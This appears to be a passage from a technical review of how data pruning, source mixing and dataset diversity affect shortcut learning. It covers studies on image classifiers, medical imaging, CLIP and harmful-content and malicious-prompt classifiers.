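To build the smaller training set, the method first takes examples with a high cue score, meaning the cue does not explain them. It then fills the remaining places with examples that fit the cue. If the set is fairly large, it picks those with the easiest content, because examples with an easy cue and hard content teach the shortcut. If the set is small, it samples across all levels of content difficulty to keep some variety.

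This used a tenth of the data and no group labels, and it beat training on the full set by 6 to 27 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, though, a random sample balanced with group labels did about as well, so most of the benefit there probably came from the balance between groups rather than from the choice of individual examples. The method's main advantage on those datasets is that it approximates the balance without labels. It beat the balanced sample more clearly on the colored digits and MetaShift. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

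### Deleting examples by their estimated effect

Difficulty is only an indirect sign that an example teaches a shortcut. Data attribution instead estimates how each training example affects a model's predictions. *Better than Balancing* (2023) proposed using these estimates to find and delete the examples that contribute most to a shortcut. In 2024, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues developed this approach in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* and tested it on four datasets.

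They approximate a model's score on a test example z by a sum over the training examples:

predicted score on z = Σ τ_i(z), summed over the training examples i that the builder keeps.

The score is the log-odds the model gives to the correct class, and τ_i(z) is the estimated contribution of training example i. If τ_i(z) is negative, deleting example i should improve the prediction for z. Jain and colleagues estimated these contributions from the gradients of 100 models, each trained on half the data.

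They then took a small validation set with group labels and averaged the contributions within each group. They combined these averages into one score for each training example, giving more weight to groups on which the original model had a higher loss, and deleted every example with a negative score. The training examples needed no group labels. Auto-D3M, an automatic version, doesn't need group labels on the validation set either. It finds validation examples whose predictions depend on an unusual set of training examples and treats those validation examples as a group.

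| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Random deletion until groups are equal | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

D3M beat random balancing on all four datasets, even though random balancing uses group labels for the whole training set. The gains were largest on MultiNLI and CelebA-Age, where the task is to tell young people from old. CelebA-Age has about 40,000 examples that fit a correlation between age and gender and about 10,000 that do not, so balancing it requires deleting about 30,000 examples. D3M reached its best result after deleting about 10,000.

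Some of this gain may come from removing mislabeled photographs, which can help a classifier even if it has not learned a shortcut. Jain and colleagues found many labeling errors when they inspected the kinds of examples with the worst scores, such as "young" people with gray hair. On MultiNLI, the automatic version also needed the researchers to look through the candidate groupings and pick the one that captured negation.

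Comparing gains across studies can mislead because the starting points differ. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% in this study, 74.8% in Mulchandani and Kim's and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's. The final accuracies were much closer, at 87.2%, 90.9% and 91.9%.

### Pruning for efficiency can make a classifier less fair

Most data pruning is instead meant to reduce training compute without lowering average accuracy. It can still harm particular groups even when average accuracy stays the same. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested five ways of scoring examples on ten datasets with misleading cues. Smaller training sets that gave similar average accuracy often gave very different worst-group accuracy. The result depended on the scoring method, the rule for choosing examples from the scores, and how many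 examples remained.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found a similar problem with whole classes. One pruning method had among the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. But when it kept 10% of the data, it deleted some classes entirely, and it tended to remove the ones that were hardest to learn. The other methods tested also left large differences in accuracy between classes, although some did slightly better than training on the full set.

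Deleting the same share of each class from a harmful-content classifier's training data ensures that some harmful examples remain, but it does not protect rare kinds of harm. For example, deleting the hardest harmful examples could remove most coded threats if they are rare and hard to recognize.

Vysogorets and colleagues' remedy is to keep a larger share of the classes that a preliminary model gets wrong more often, and to delete at random within each class. To keep half of the data from two equally large classes with error rates of 10% and 30%, the method keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. On CIFAR-100, deleting half of the data this way raised one network's accuracy on its worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered its average accuracy by less than six points.

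They explain the benefit with two classes that follow bell curves, one twice as wide as the other. If the classes are equally common, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Keeping twice as many examples from the wide class moves the threshold to where both errors are 9.1%, so equal class sizes are not always the right target.

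It also matters that the examples are deleted at random. In the same model, a standard pruning rule that deletes the examples closest to the center of each class changes the class sizes in the right direction but doesn't move the threshold, while deleting the same numbers of examples at random does. The main experiments in *DRoP* measure accuracy by class and do not involve misleading cues, but the method also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

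### Removing a cue after training

All of these methods delete examples before training the final model. A company that finds that a finished classifier relies on a misleading cue might prefer to delete the responsible examples and train it a little longer. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) found that this did not work for cues planted in a few images.

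They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to anywhere from one to several thousand training images of one class. They then measured how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the network's probability for that class by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three images out of 50,000 or more were enough to significantly increase how often this happened. Outright errors became more common only after about 10 to 100 planted images. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a normal validation set would not have revealed the problem.

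Yang and colleagues then tried two ways of removing the planted images' influence from trained networks. One was to continue training without those images for 70 more passes, as many as in the original training. The other used a mathematical approximation of what the network would have been without them. Both left the networks about as sensitive to the pattern as before. One likely reason further training failed is that none of the remaining images contained the pattern, so nothing penalized the network for responding to it.

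Retraining from scratch should work, since a new network would never be trained on the pattern, but the experiment did not include it. Penalizing large weights and adding noise to the training images each reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Yang and colleagues chose their images at random and found that three were sometimes enough to have an effect, whereas Mulchandani and Kim found almost no effect from 100 easy images. The results are compatible because measuring shifts in probability detects smaller effects than counting errors, and because the strongest noise pattern covered the whole image. The architecture also mattered, since simple networks learned a small square from fewer than 100 images, while the deeper networks used for CIFAR-10 did not.

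### When a more imbalanced training set helps

Researchers usually delete examples so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) describe a case in which this is the worst possible setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to classify the sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even.

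Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples for which the shortcut gave the right answer, but kept the training set at 16,384 examples. They tested each model on 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut was always wrong, and counted a run as successful if the model got all of them right at some point in training.

| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
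|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

Their explanation is "shortcut saturation". When 90% of the examples fit the shortcut, the model learns it quickly and then has almost no loss left on those examples, so the remaining 10% provide most of the training signal. Based on the number of examples alone, their signal should be at least nine times as strong, and in the larger model it was about 17 times as strong by the end of training. A two-layer model can use this signal to learn the sum while still getting the other examples right, but a one-layer model usually stays with the shortcut.

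This does not mean that a builder should add misleading correlations. At 50%, the shortcut is useless, and the larger model did not learn it. The model failed because it did not learn the sum either. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using only numbers from 0 to 10, the larger model succeeded in every run on balanced data. Imbalance may therefore help only on tasks where the correct rule is hard to find without some other signal to start from.

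The successes were also fragile. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at some point, but 15 of those later returned to the shortcut. The advantage of two layers disappeared in one variant of the task, where a one-layer model had the best result. Chou and Hoang did not test deletion, which would also have made the training set smaller. Still, their results are a reason to check whether the model can learn the core feature from a balanced training set.

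### From planted cues to safety data

These experiments used photographs, digits, sentence pairs and number sequences. None of them trained a harmful-content classifier, a reward model or an activation probe.

A researcher who plants a cue knows exactly which examples contain it, can score their difficulty before adding it, and can test the same input with and without it. To test its own classifier this way, a company could add an unusual closing phrase to 100 hard harmful prompts in one copy of the training set and to 100 easy ones in another. It could then train a classifier on each copy and count how many harmless prompts each flags when they end with the phrase. This would measure how easily the classifier picks up a new cue, but it would not find the cues already in the data.

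Real cues are also harder to separate from the content than planted ones. Mulchandani and Kim assume that the core feature is present in every example and always gives the right label. A planted line has nothing to do with what a photograph shows, so adding it doesn't affect that assumption. But safety labels often depend on human judgments about borderline cases, and a slur is part of what makes many attacks hateful. Some of the hardest examples in such a dataset will be labeling mistakes that a builder should delete, while others will be borderline cases that the classifier most needs to learn.

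In the set of 1,000 forum posts, for example, the hardest examples for a model that learned early to flag slurs would be the 20 harmless quotations and the 20 attacks without slurs. Deleting the hardest 4% of each class would remove all 40 and leave a training set in which the slur always indicates hate.

Before deleting anything, a builder who suspects a particular cue can mark the examples that contain it and see how they rank in difficulty within their class. If they are spread evenly, deleting the hardest examples may weaken the shortcut. If they cluster among the easy examples, deleting the hardest will probably strengthen the shortcut, and the builder needs group labels or a method that estimates them. A list of slurs makes this check easy, but no such list exists for the writing style of a particular website or text generator.

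## Studies that add or remove whole sources of data

A developer who suspects that a classifier has learned to recognize a website or a text generator can add or remove all the data from that source, retrain, and see what changes. Researchers have mostly made this comparison with medical data and photographs.

### One hospital or two

Compton and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital: MIMIC with 243,000 images, CheXpert with 192,000, NIH with 113,000 and PadChest with 100,000. They defined nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second, then tested both on new patients from the two hospitals. They made 108 comparisons, covering every label and hospital pairing.

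This setup favors adding the second hospital's images, because they make the training data more like the test data. Worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 comparisons, the 43% mentioned earlier. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that training on data from two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUROC, but both can rise while the classifier becomes less accurate for one group of patients.

The share rose to 51% when Compton and colleagues held the training set's size fixed by drawing a random sample from each two-hospital set. This also replaces some of the first hospital's images with images from the second. For example, a sample of 243,000 images from MIMIC and NIH combined contains only about 166,000 from MIMIC.

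The fixed-size comparison therefore helps a builder who has the budget to label a certain number of examples decide where to get them, while the full-size comparison helps one who already has a second dataset decide whether to use it. Without the fixed-size comparison, nobody can tell whether a gain came from the variety of the data or the quantity. This distinction also matters for lie detectors trained on growing collections of data.

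### Which patients the classifier got wrong

Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the MIMIC images and 1.3% of the NIH images, so in the combined data, knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict the disease. Relying on the hospital makes a classifier more accurate on sick patients at MIMIC and healthy patients at NIH, which Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group. It makes the classifier less accurate on healthy patients at MIMIC and sick patients at NIH, the leftover group. Learning more about the disease itself should not reduce accuracy on either group.

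In 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group. The patients for whom accuracy was lowest belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47, but this is weaker evidence because the same was true in 48 of the 61 other comparisons. A classifier can learn the shortcut and still improve overall, for instance if the first hospital had too few sick patients to learn the disease from.

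A simple classifier using the networks' internal representations could tell any two hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that weren't in the networks' training data. It identified the disease from the same representations only 70–80% of the time. A network trained to recognize the hospital from an 8-by-8-pixel square at the center of the image picked the right one of the four hospitals 73% of the time.

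For most diseases, adding data from a second hospital did more harm if the disease was rarer there than at the first. The rates of pneumonia and cardiomegaly both vary widely between hospitals, but pneumonia classifiers often got much worse with the added data, while cardiomegaly classifiers almost always improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that this is because cardiomegaly is easier to detect: the median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. Their explanation fits the two-source calculation, in which the best classifier relies on the source only when the source predicts the label better than the content does. They did not test the explanation, and differences in how the hospitals label diseases could also be responsible.

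*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a similar decline in breast screening. Models trained only on the target dataset did best. They did worse with one outside dataset added, and worse still with two. At a fixed threshold, the share of abnormal mammograms the models caught fell from about 66% to 53–55%, while their accuracy on normal ones hardly changed. The paper attributes the decline to differences between the datasets in general. A source shortcut would produce the same pattern, because the outside datasets had a higher share of abnormal images, so a model could learn that images from the target dataset are usually normal.

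### Why balancing did not always help

Compton and colleagues also tried removing the correlation between hospital and disease. They deleted healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer until it was equally common in both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but the balanced data from both hospitals beat the first hospital's data alone in only 33 of those 45.

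One reason is that balancing can remove a lot of data. Raising NIH's pneumonia rate to match MIMIC's would mean deleting about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images. Of the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing made the classifier worse in 26. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of all comparisons, but in only 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed.

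Balancing can also leave part of the shortcut in place. It makes disease independent of hospital across the dataset, but the two can still be related among images that look alike. Suppose a hazy patch can come from either a disease or one hospital's scanner. If the image does not fully reveal the hospital, the classifier's estimate of the disease will depend on its estimate of the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The atelectasis networks also carried the least information about the hospital, as this theory would predict, though still enough to identify it 93% of the time.

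Compton and colleagues selected each network by a validation score that did not separate patients by hospital. A developer who tracked each hospital's score separately might lose less performance when adding a second hospital.

### Predicting which sources will help

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a way to choose data sources before training on them. They used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each hospital. Adding patients from one particular hospital to the training data raised AUROC by 0.08 at one test hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

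Their rule has three steps:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's patients from the target hospital's.
2. Average the probability it gives that the candidate's patients came from the candidate. An average near 0.5 means the two hospitals look alike, and one near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.
3. Add the hospitals with the lowest averages first.

At one hospital, adding training data from the three closest hospitals raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same number of patients drawn from all the hospitals left it at 0.842, so the choice of sources mattered more than the additional data.

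The general evidence for the rule is weaker. Across all pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of only −0.30 with the change in performance when another hospital's data replaced the target hospital's data rather than being added to it, so the score explained about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex and race did not significantly predict the change. The effect on the worst subgroup was also inconsistent, probably because the subgroups were small. Adding the three closest hospitals raised that subgroup's accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another.

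The rule would not have helped with the chest X-rays, because any two of those hospitals are easy to tell apart, so every candidate would score close to 1. A recognizable source is harmless if it does not predict the label, so a builder should also compare how common the positive label is in each source.

In *CTRL Your Shift* (2025), as in the bound by Crammer and colleagues, a source does more harm the more it differs from the target and the larger its share of the training data. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) proposes a coefficient for ranking sources before anyone has collected outcomes from them. Both 2025 papers treat differences between sources as random changes in how common different kinds of cases are. That may fit ordinary variation between hospitals better than it fits a single strong cue, such as a particular scanner's mark.

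### Diversity and the robustness of CLIP

Some of the best-known evidence for broad data comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Earlier image models had mostly learned from ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labeled photographs. On a new test set collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's, the earlier models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy and CLIP lost about 6.

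Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to explain the difference. More accurate models usually do better on new tests as well, so they measured

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − the accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained model that does equally well on ImageNet.

If ImageNet-trained models with 75% accuracy typically score 63% on the new test, a model with 75% accuracy that scores 69% on it has an effective robustness of 6 points.

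"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness. It ruled out the number of images because earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test whether learning from language was responsible, the study trained models on 463,622 ImageNet images with their original text recovered from Flickr. These models were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet models. The study also found evidence against two other explanations, the text prompts used in testing and CLIP's training objective. Only the images themselves remained, and the paper concluded that CLIP was robust because its images were more diverse.

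They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not vary diversity on its own. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) did vary it on its own, using specially constructed training sets, and found that CLIP needed training data from diverse domains to generalize to a new one. Even with such data, CLIP could fail on unfamiliar combinations of domain and object.

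Images can be made more diverse without adding sources. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the greatest robustness on objects photographed from unusual angles.

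Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mix of 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a dataset collected from across the web. These models were less robust than models trained on 15 million images from the better source alone, but more robust than models trained on 15 million from the other. Using all 30 million images gave the same intermediate robustness. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that mixing sources gives intermediate robustness in a simple linear model, where training on both sources in effect averages the classifiers trained on each.

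The studies are compatible, since a single large website can contain much more varied images than ImageNet. A mixture can be safer for a builder who does not know what kind of images to expect, because it avoids the worst result on each test. Because effective robustness excludes general gains in accuracy, 30 million images could still be more useful than 15 million. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately on several unfamiliar test sets and taking more data from the sources that perform better.

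### Measuring the variety that matters

Whether variety in training data helps depends on what varies. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate 1.5 million math problems and 1.5 million sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. From these they drew 300 training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples, trained a model on each, and tested it on seven unfamiliar benchmarks for its task.

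To measure diversity, they calculated the gradient of each example, which is the direction in which training on it would push a small language model's weights. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the variation that lie along each independent direction, the diversity score is

G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

A dataset whose examples all push in the same direction scores 1, and one whose examples are spread evenly over 50 independent directions scores 50.

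Among training sets of 100,000 examples, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with out-of-distribution performance on both tasks. A diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000. In-distribution performance depended more on size and less on diversity than out-of-distribution performance did.

Jung and colleagues then compared two ways of making math problems more varied. One training set started from 10,000 different problems and used only 100 personas, which are descriptions of a character that the model writes for. The other started from 100 problems and used 10,000 personas, which varied the topics and wording but not the reasoning. With 10,000 examples, training on the first set gave 55% of the accuracy of a model trained on all the data, compared with 38% for the second set. Even with 50,000 examples, the second set gave only 42%. The second set had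 scored higher on a standard measure of diversity based on meaning.

A safety team could make the same mistake by rewriting a few harmful requests in thousands of voices. In these experiments, all the examples for each task came from the same generation process, so a model had no differences between sources to exploit. The experiments therefore don't show that adding sources is safe.

### Training on many misleading cues

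Training a model on examples where enough different shortcuts fail might make it rely less on shortcuts in general. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about images. They identified 124 kinds of misleading cue from 11,225 GPT-4o errors, such as an open umbrella that leads a model to answer that it is raining on a sunny day. For each kind, they kept the original image and generated ten more in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer.

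They trained two models on most of the kinds and tested them on the rest. The table shows accuracy on original images with unfamiliar cues and on ordinary images from the same benchmarks.

| Additional training | Qwen, unfamiliar cues | Qwen, ordinary images | Llama, unfamiliar cues | Llama, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary images | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
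| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Both | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on misleading cues greatly improved accuracy on new ones but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 14 to 17 points. A further experiment gradually replaced ordinary training images with misleading ones. As the number of kinds of cue increased, accuracy rose on unfamiliar cues and fell on ordinary images. The size of the training set cannot explain these changes, because images were replaced rather than added.

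Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary examples. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut, which was to reject the most obvious answer, because that answer was wrong in every misleading image. Adding ordinary examples recovered part of the lost accuracy, which fits both explanations. A harmful-content classifier could learn a similar shortcut if it were trained only on harmless quotations of slurs and on attacks without slurs, because it could learn that a slur means a post is harmless.

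### Complexity and diversity

Diverse data can also make a model follow the wrong rule more consistently. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which here wrongly produces a question that starts with "Doesn't". Both rules worked for every question in the training data.

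The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy. Some were complex, with a clause that interrupts the main sentence, like the one about the unicorn. None of the 50 training runs learned the correct rule without these complex sentences, but most did when all the copied sentences were complex. The complex sentences made it useful for the model to track sentence structure, although they did not directly contradict the simpler rule, since copying involves no questions.

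Qin and colleagues measured diversity separately, as the number of grammatical structures among the copied sentences, while keeping the number of sentences fixed. With fewer than five structures, models memorized the ones they had seen. With about five to 20, training was unstable and the results varied between runs. With 50 or more, models reliably applied one general rule. When nearly all the sentences were simple, this rule was the wrong one, and greater diversity made the models follow it more consistently.

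In these experiments, complexity determined which rule the models learned, and diversity determined whether they learned a general rule. All the models had perfect in-distribution accuracy, so an ordinary validation set would not have distinguished them. The experiments used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, and safety data has no equally clear measure of complexity. But even a million varied posts would not require a classifier to learn anything beyond the slur if every slur in them were part of an attack.

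### Losses that averages hide

Adding a data source can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it rely more on shortcuts. Jung and colleagues trained models on sentence pairs and found that adding two large datasets, MultiNLI and SNLI, to a third called WANLI raised average accuracy on eight unfamiliar tests from 65.7% to 66.2%. But accuracy on HANS, a test designed to make common shortcuts fail, fell from 89.3% to 80.2%.

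This can also happen within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds to thousands of models on each of several datasets, then searched the out-of-distribution test data for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Across models, in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on chest X-rays from a hospital not in the training data. But on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, the correlation was −0.60.

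The trend on most of the images can be the opposite of the overall trend if the differences on the remaining images are larger. For example, one model might score 80% on 770 images and 50% on another 230, while a second scores 78% and 80%. The second model is better overall, at 78.5% against 73.1%, but worse on the group of 770, which is more than three quarters of the images.

A search for a negative correlation could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation, so difficult or mislabeled images alone don't explain the reversal. The subset with a reversal contained about 25,000 of the 52,823 comments in CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments, but only 250 of the 3,929 images in a set of drawings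 and photographs.

These results make the reversals that Teney and colleagues found look less exceptional, since a reversal can affect much of a test set without showing in the overall result. However, the search takes a lot of compute because it requires so many models. A builder who adds a source can instead compare accuracy before and after for each combination of source and label, which takes less compute but misses any drop in accuracy for a group nobody has recorded.

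## Harmful-content classifiers tested on unfamiliar datasets

Developers often train a harmful-content classifier on several pooled public datasets. These datasets usually differ from ordinary traffic, because abuse is too rare for a random sample to contain much of it. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of randomly collected tweets are abusive. Dataset builders therefore get harmful examples by searching for slurs, collecting comments from users a website has blocked, or having a language model write harmful requests. The harmless examples may come from a different source, such as office emails.

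The datasets therefore differ in style, share of harmful items and definition of harm. Pooling them is like the earlier example with two sources of posts, where the most accurate classifier labeled each post by its source and ignored its content.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's study of malicious prompts is the most direct test of this. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn. The classifiers were activation probes, but they were trained on the same kind of pooled data as classifiers that read text.

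The drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 mentioned earlier was for one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. On three others the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison for each dataset separately:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when trained on the same dataset and others | Accuracy when the dataset is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
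| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little, but four of the six gaps are 16 points or more. Enron consists of harmless business emails, so accuracy on it is the share that the classifier did not flag. The false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had not trained on Enron.

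Results also differed widely between similar datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain only harmful requests, but when Fomin left each out of training in turn, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench.

These accuracies all use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold varied a lot between datasets. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a poorly chosen threshold rather than a failure to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. A company launching a new service would have the same problem, since it would not yet have labeled traffic to set the threshold with.

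### Do the classifiers recognize the dataset?

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main classifier, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them inactive for any given prompt. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

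This shows that the information is there, but not that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it. To look for signs that it does, Fomin measured how much the weights of the 50 most heavily weighted sparse features changed when a dataset was left out. For 14 of the 50, leaving out some dataset at least halved the weight or reversed its sign. Six of those 14 would have passed a simpler check, because they were clearly more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones in the full collection.

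Yet removing all 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied by dataset, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one and falling by 34 on another. If the classifier had used dataset identity only as a shortcut, average accuracy should have risen. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify malicious prompts, so removing them also removes some of the information the classifier needs.

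Fomin tried seven remedies, including balancing the classes, giving small datasets more weight, and training the classifier to discard information about which dataset a prompt came from. They changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Reweighting was unlikely to break the link between dataset and label, because it can't supply harmless prompts in the style of a dataset that contains only harmful ones. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels, the average gap was still 12.5 points.

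A classifier trained on pooled data can do badly on an unfamiliar dataset and still do better than one trained on less data. Fomin's closest test of this left out a whole category of related datasets at once. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench together fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when neither was in the training data, so training on each had improved accuracy on the other. But accuracy on one dataset of malicious emails rose by 9.9 points when two related datasets were also removed. On average, removing the related datasets lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, so additional sources in this collection usually helped a little and occasionally did harm.

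Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognize harmful conversations, has a narrower target than Fomin's classifier and did better on that target. It caught 97.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 64.7% for Fomin's classifier at a similar false-positive rate. But it caught 28.9% of the jailbreaks, compared with 59.5% for Fomin's. The two systems differ in much more than their training data, so the comparison is only weak evidence that narrowing the target helps.

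### The earlier record on hate speech

Hate-speech researchers found poor transfer between datasets years earlier. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that classifiers scored much lower on popular datasets than previously published under realistic conditions that reduced the bias in the data. The problem was most noticeable in datasets built by focused sampling, or searching for particular words or topics instead of sampling at random. One widely used collection of tweets came from searches for terms that often appear in hateful tweets, so it contains many tweets about women in sports. Classifiers trained on data like this learned to associate sports with abuse.

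Focused sampling narrows the topics in a dataset, but it made these classifiers less reliable because the narrower topics predicted the label. Reliability fell more where more of the abuse was implicit, such as a stereotype expressed without abusive words. According to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, classifiers trained on explicit abuse and less biased samples transferred well to similar datasets. This fits the theory that shortcuts do more harm when the core feature is hard to detect.

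Sampling posts at random and then searching for more abuse is a compromise. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that all had a far higher share of offensive posts than social media generally, but that this method reduced the excess. It also found that searching by keyword lowered the share of offensive posts that were abusive. Keyword searches find many posts that contain swearing but attack nobody.

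### Deleting harmless comments that only one site has

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found a case in which deleting more than half of the training data helped. They trained classifiers on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10% of them toxic, and tested them on tweets. They first sorted the comments into 20 topics using a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Eleven of these topics were specific to Wikipedia, such as citations, page formatting and copyright.

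The Wikipedia topics accounted for 58% of the harmless comments and 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier could therefore learn to treat talk about editing as a sign that a comment is harmless. That rule works on Wikipedia but helps little on Twitter, where only 21% of the harmless tweets fell into those topics.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko deleted every comment on the eleven topics, which made up 54% of the dataset. Accuracy on Wikipedia comments did not fall, and on tweets the classifier caught more abuse and raised fewer false alarms. The deletion also increased the toxic share of the training data from about 10% to about 17%, but this cannot explain the whole improvement. When they changed the ratio of toxic to harmless comments without regard to topic, the classifier either caught more abuse but raised more false alarms, or raised fewer false alarms but caught less abuse.

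The method needs no labels, so a builder can apply it before paying anyone to label the data, but a person must look at the topics and decide which are specific to the site. The method also made the training data more like the tweets used for testing. A builder whose classifier will moderate discussions among editors should keep the comments on those site-specific topics.

The classifier's success also depended on how each dataset defined its labels, which deleting topics does not change. The Wikipedia labelers marked a comment as toxic if it was likely to make someone leave the discussion. A classifier trained on those labels transferred best to tweets labeled "abusive" and worst to tweets labeled "sexist", a category that can include unfair criticism that isn't rude.

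### Automatic filtering

Automatic filtering worked less well on toxicity data. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried several methods on tweets, including the AFLite and *Dataset Cartography* filters described earlier. The resulting classifiers still tended to associate toxicity with swear words, the names of minority groups and African American English. Correcting the labels worked better than filtering the examples. Filtering removes examples but doesn't change their labels, so if labelers have consistently marked a dialect as toxic, the remaining examples will mostly teach the same mistake.

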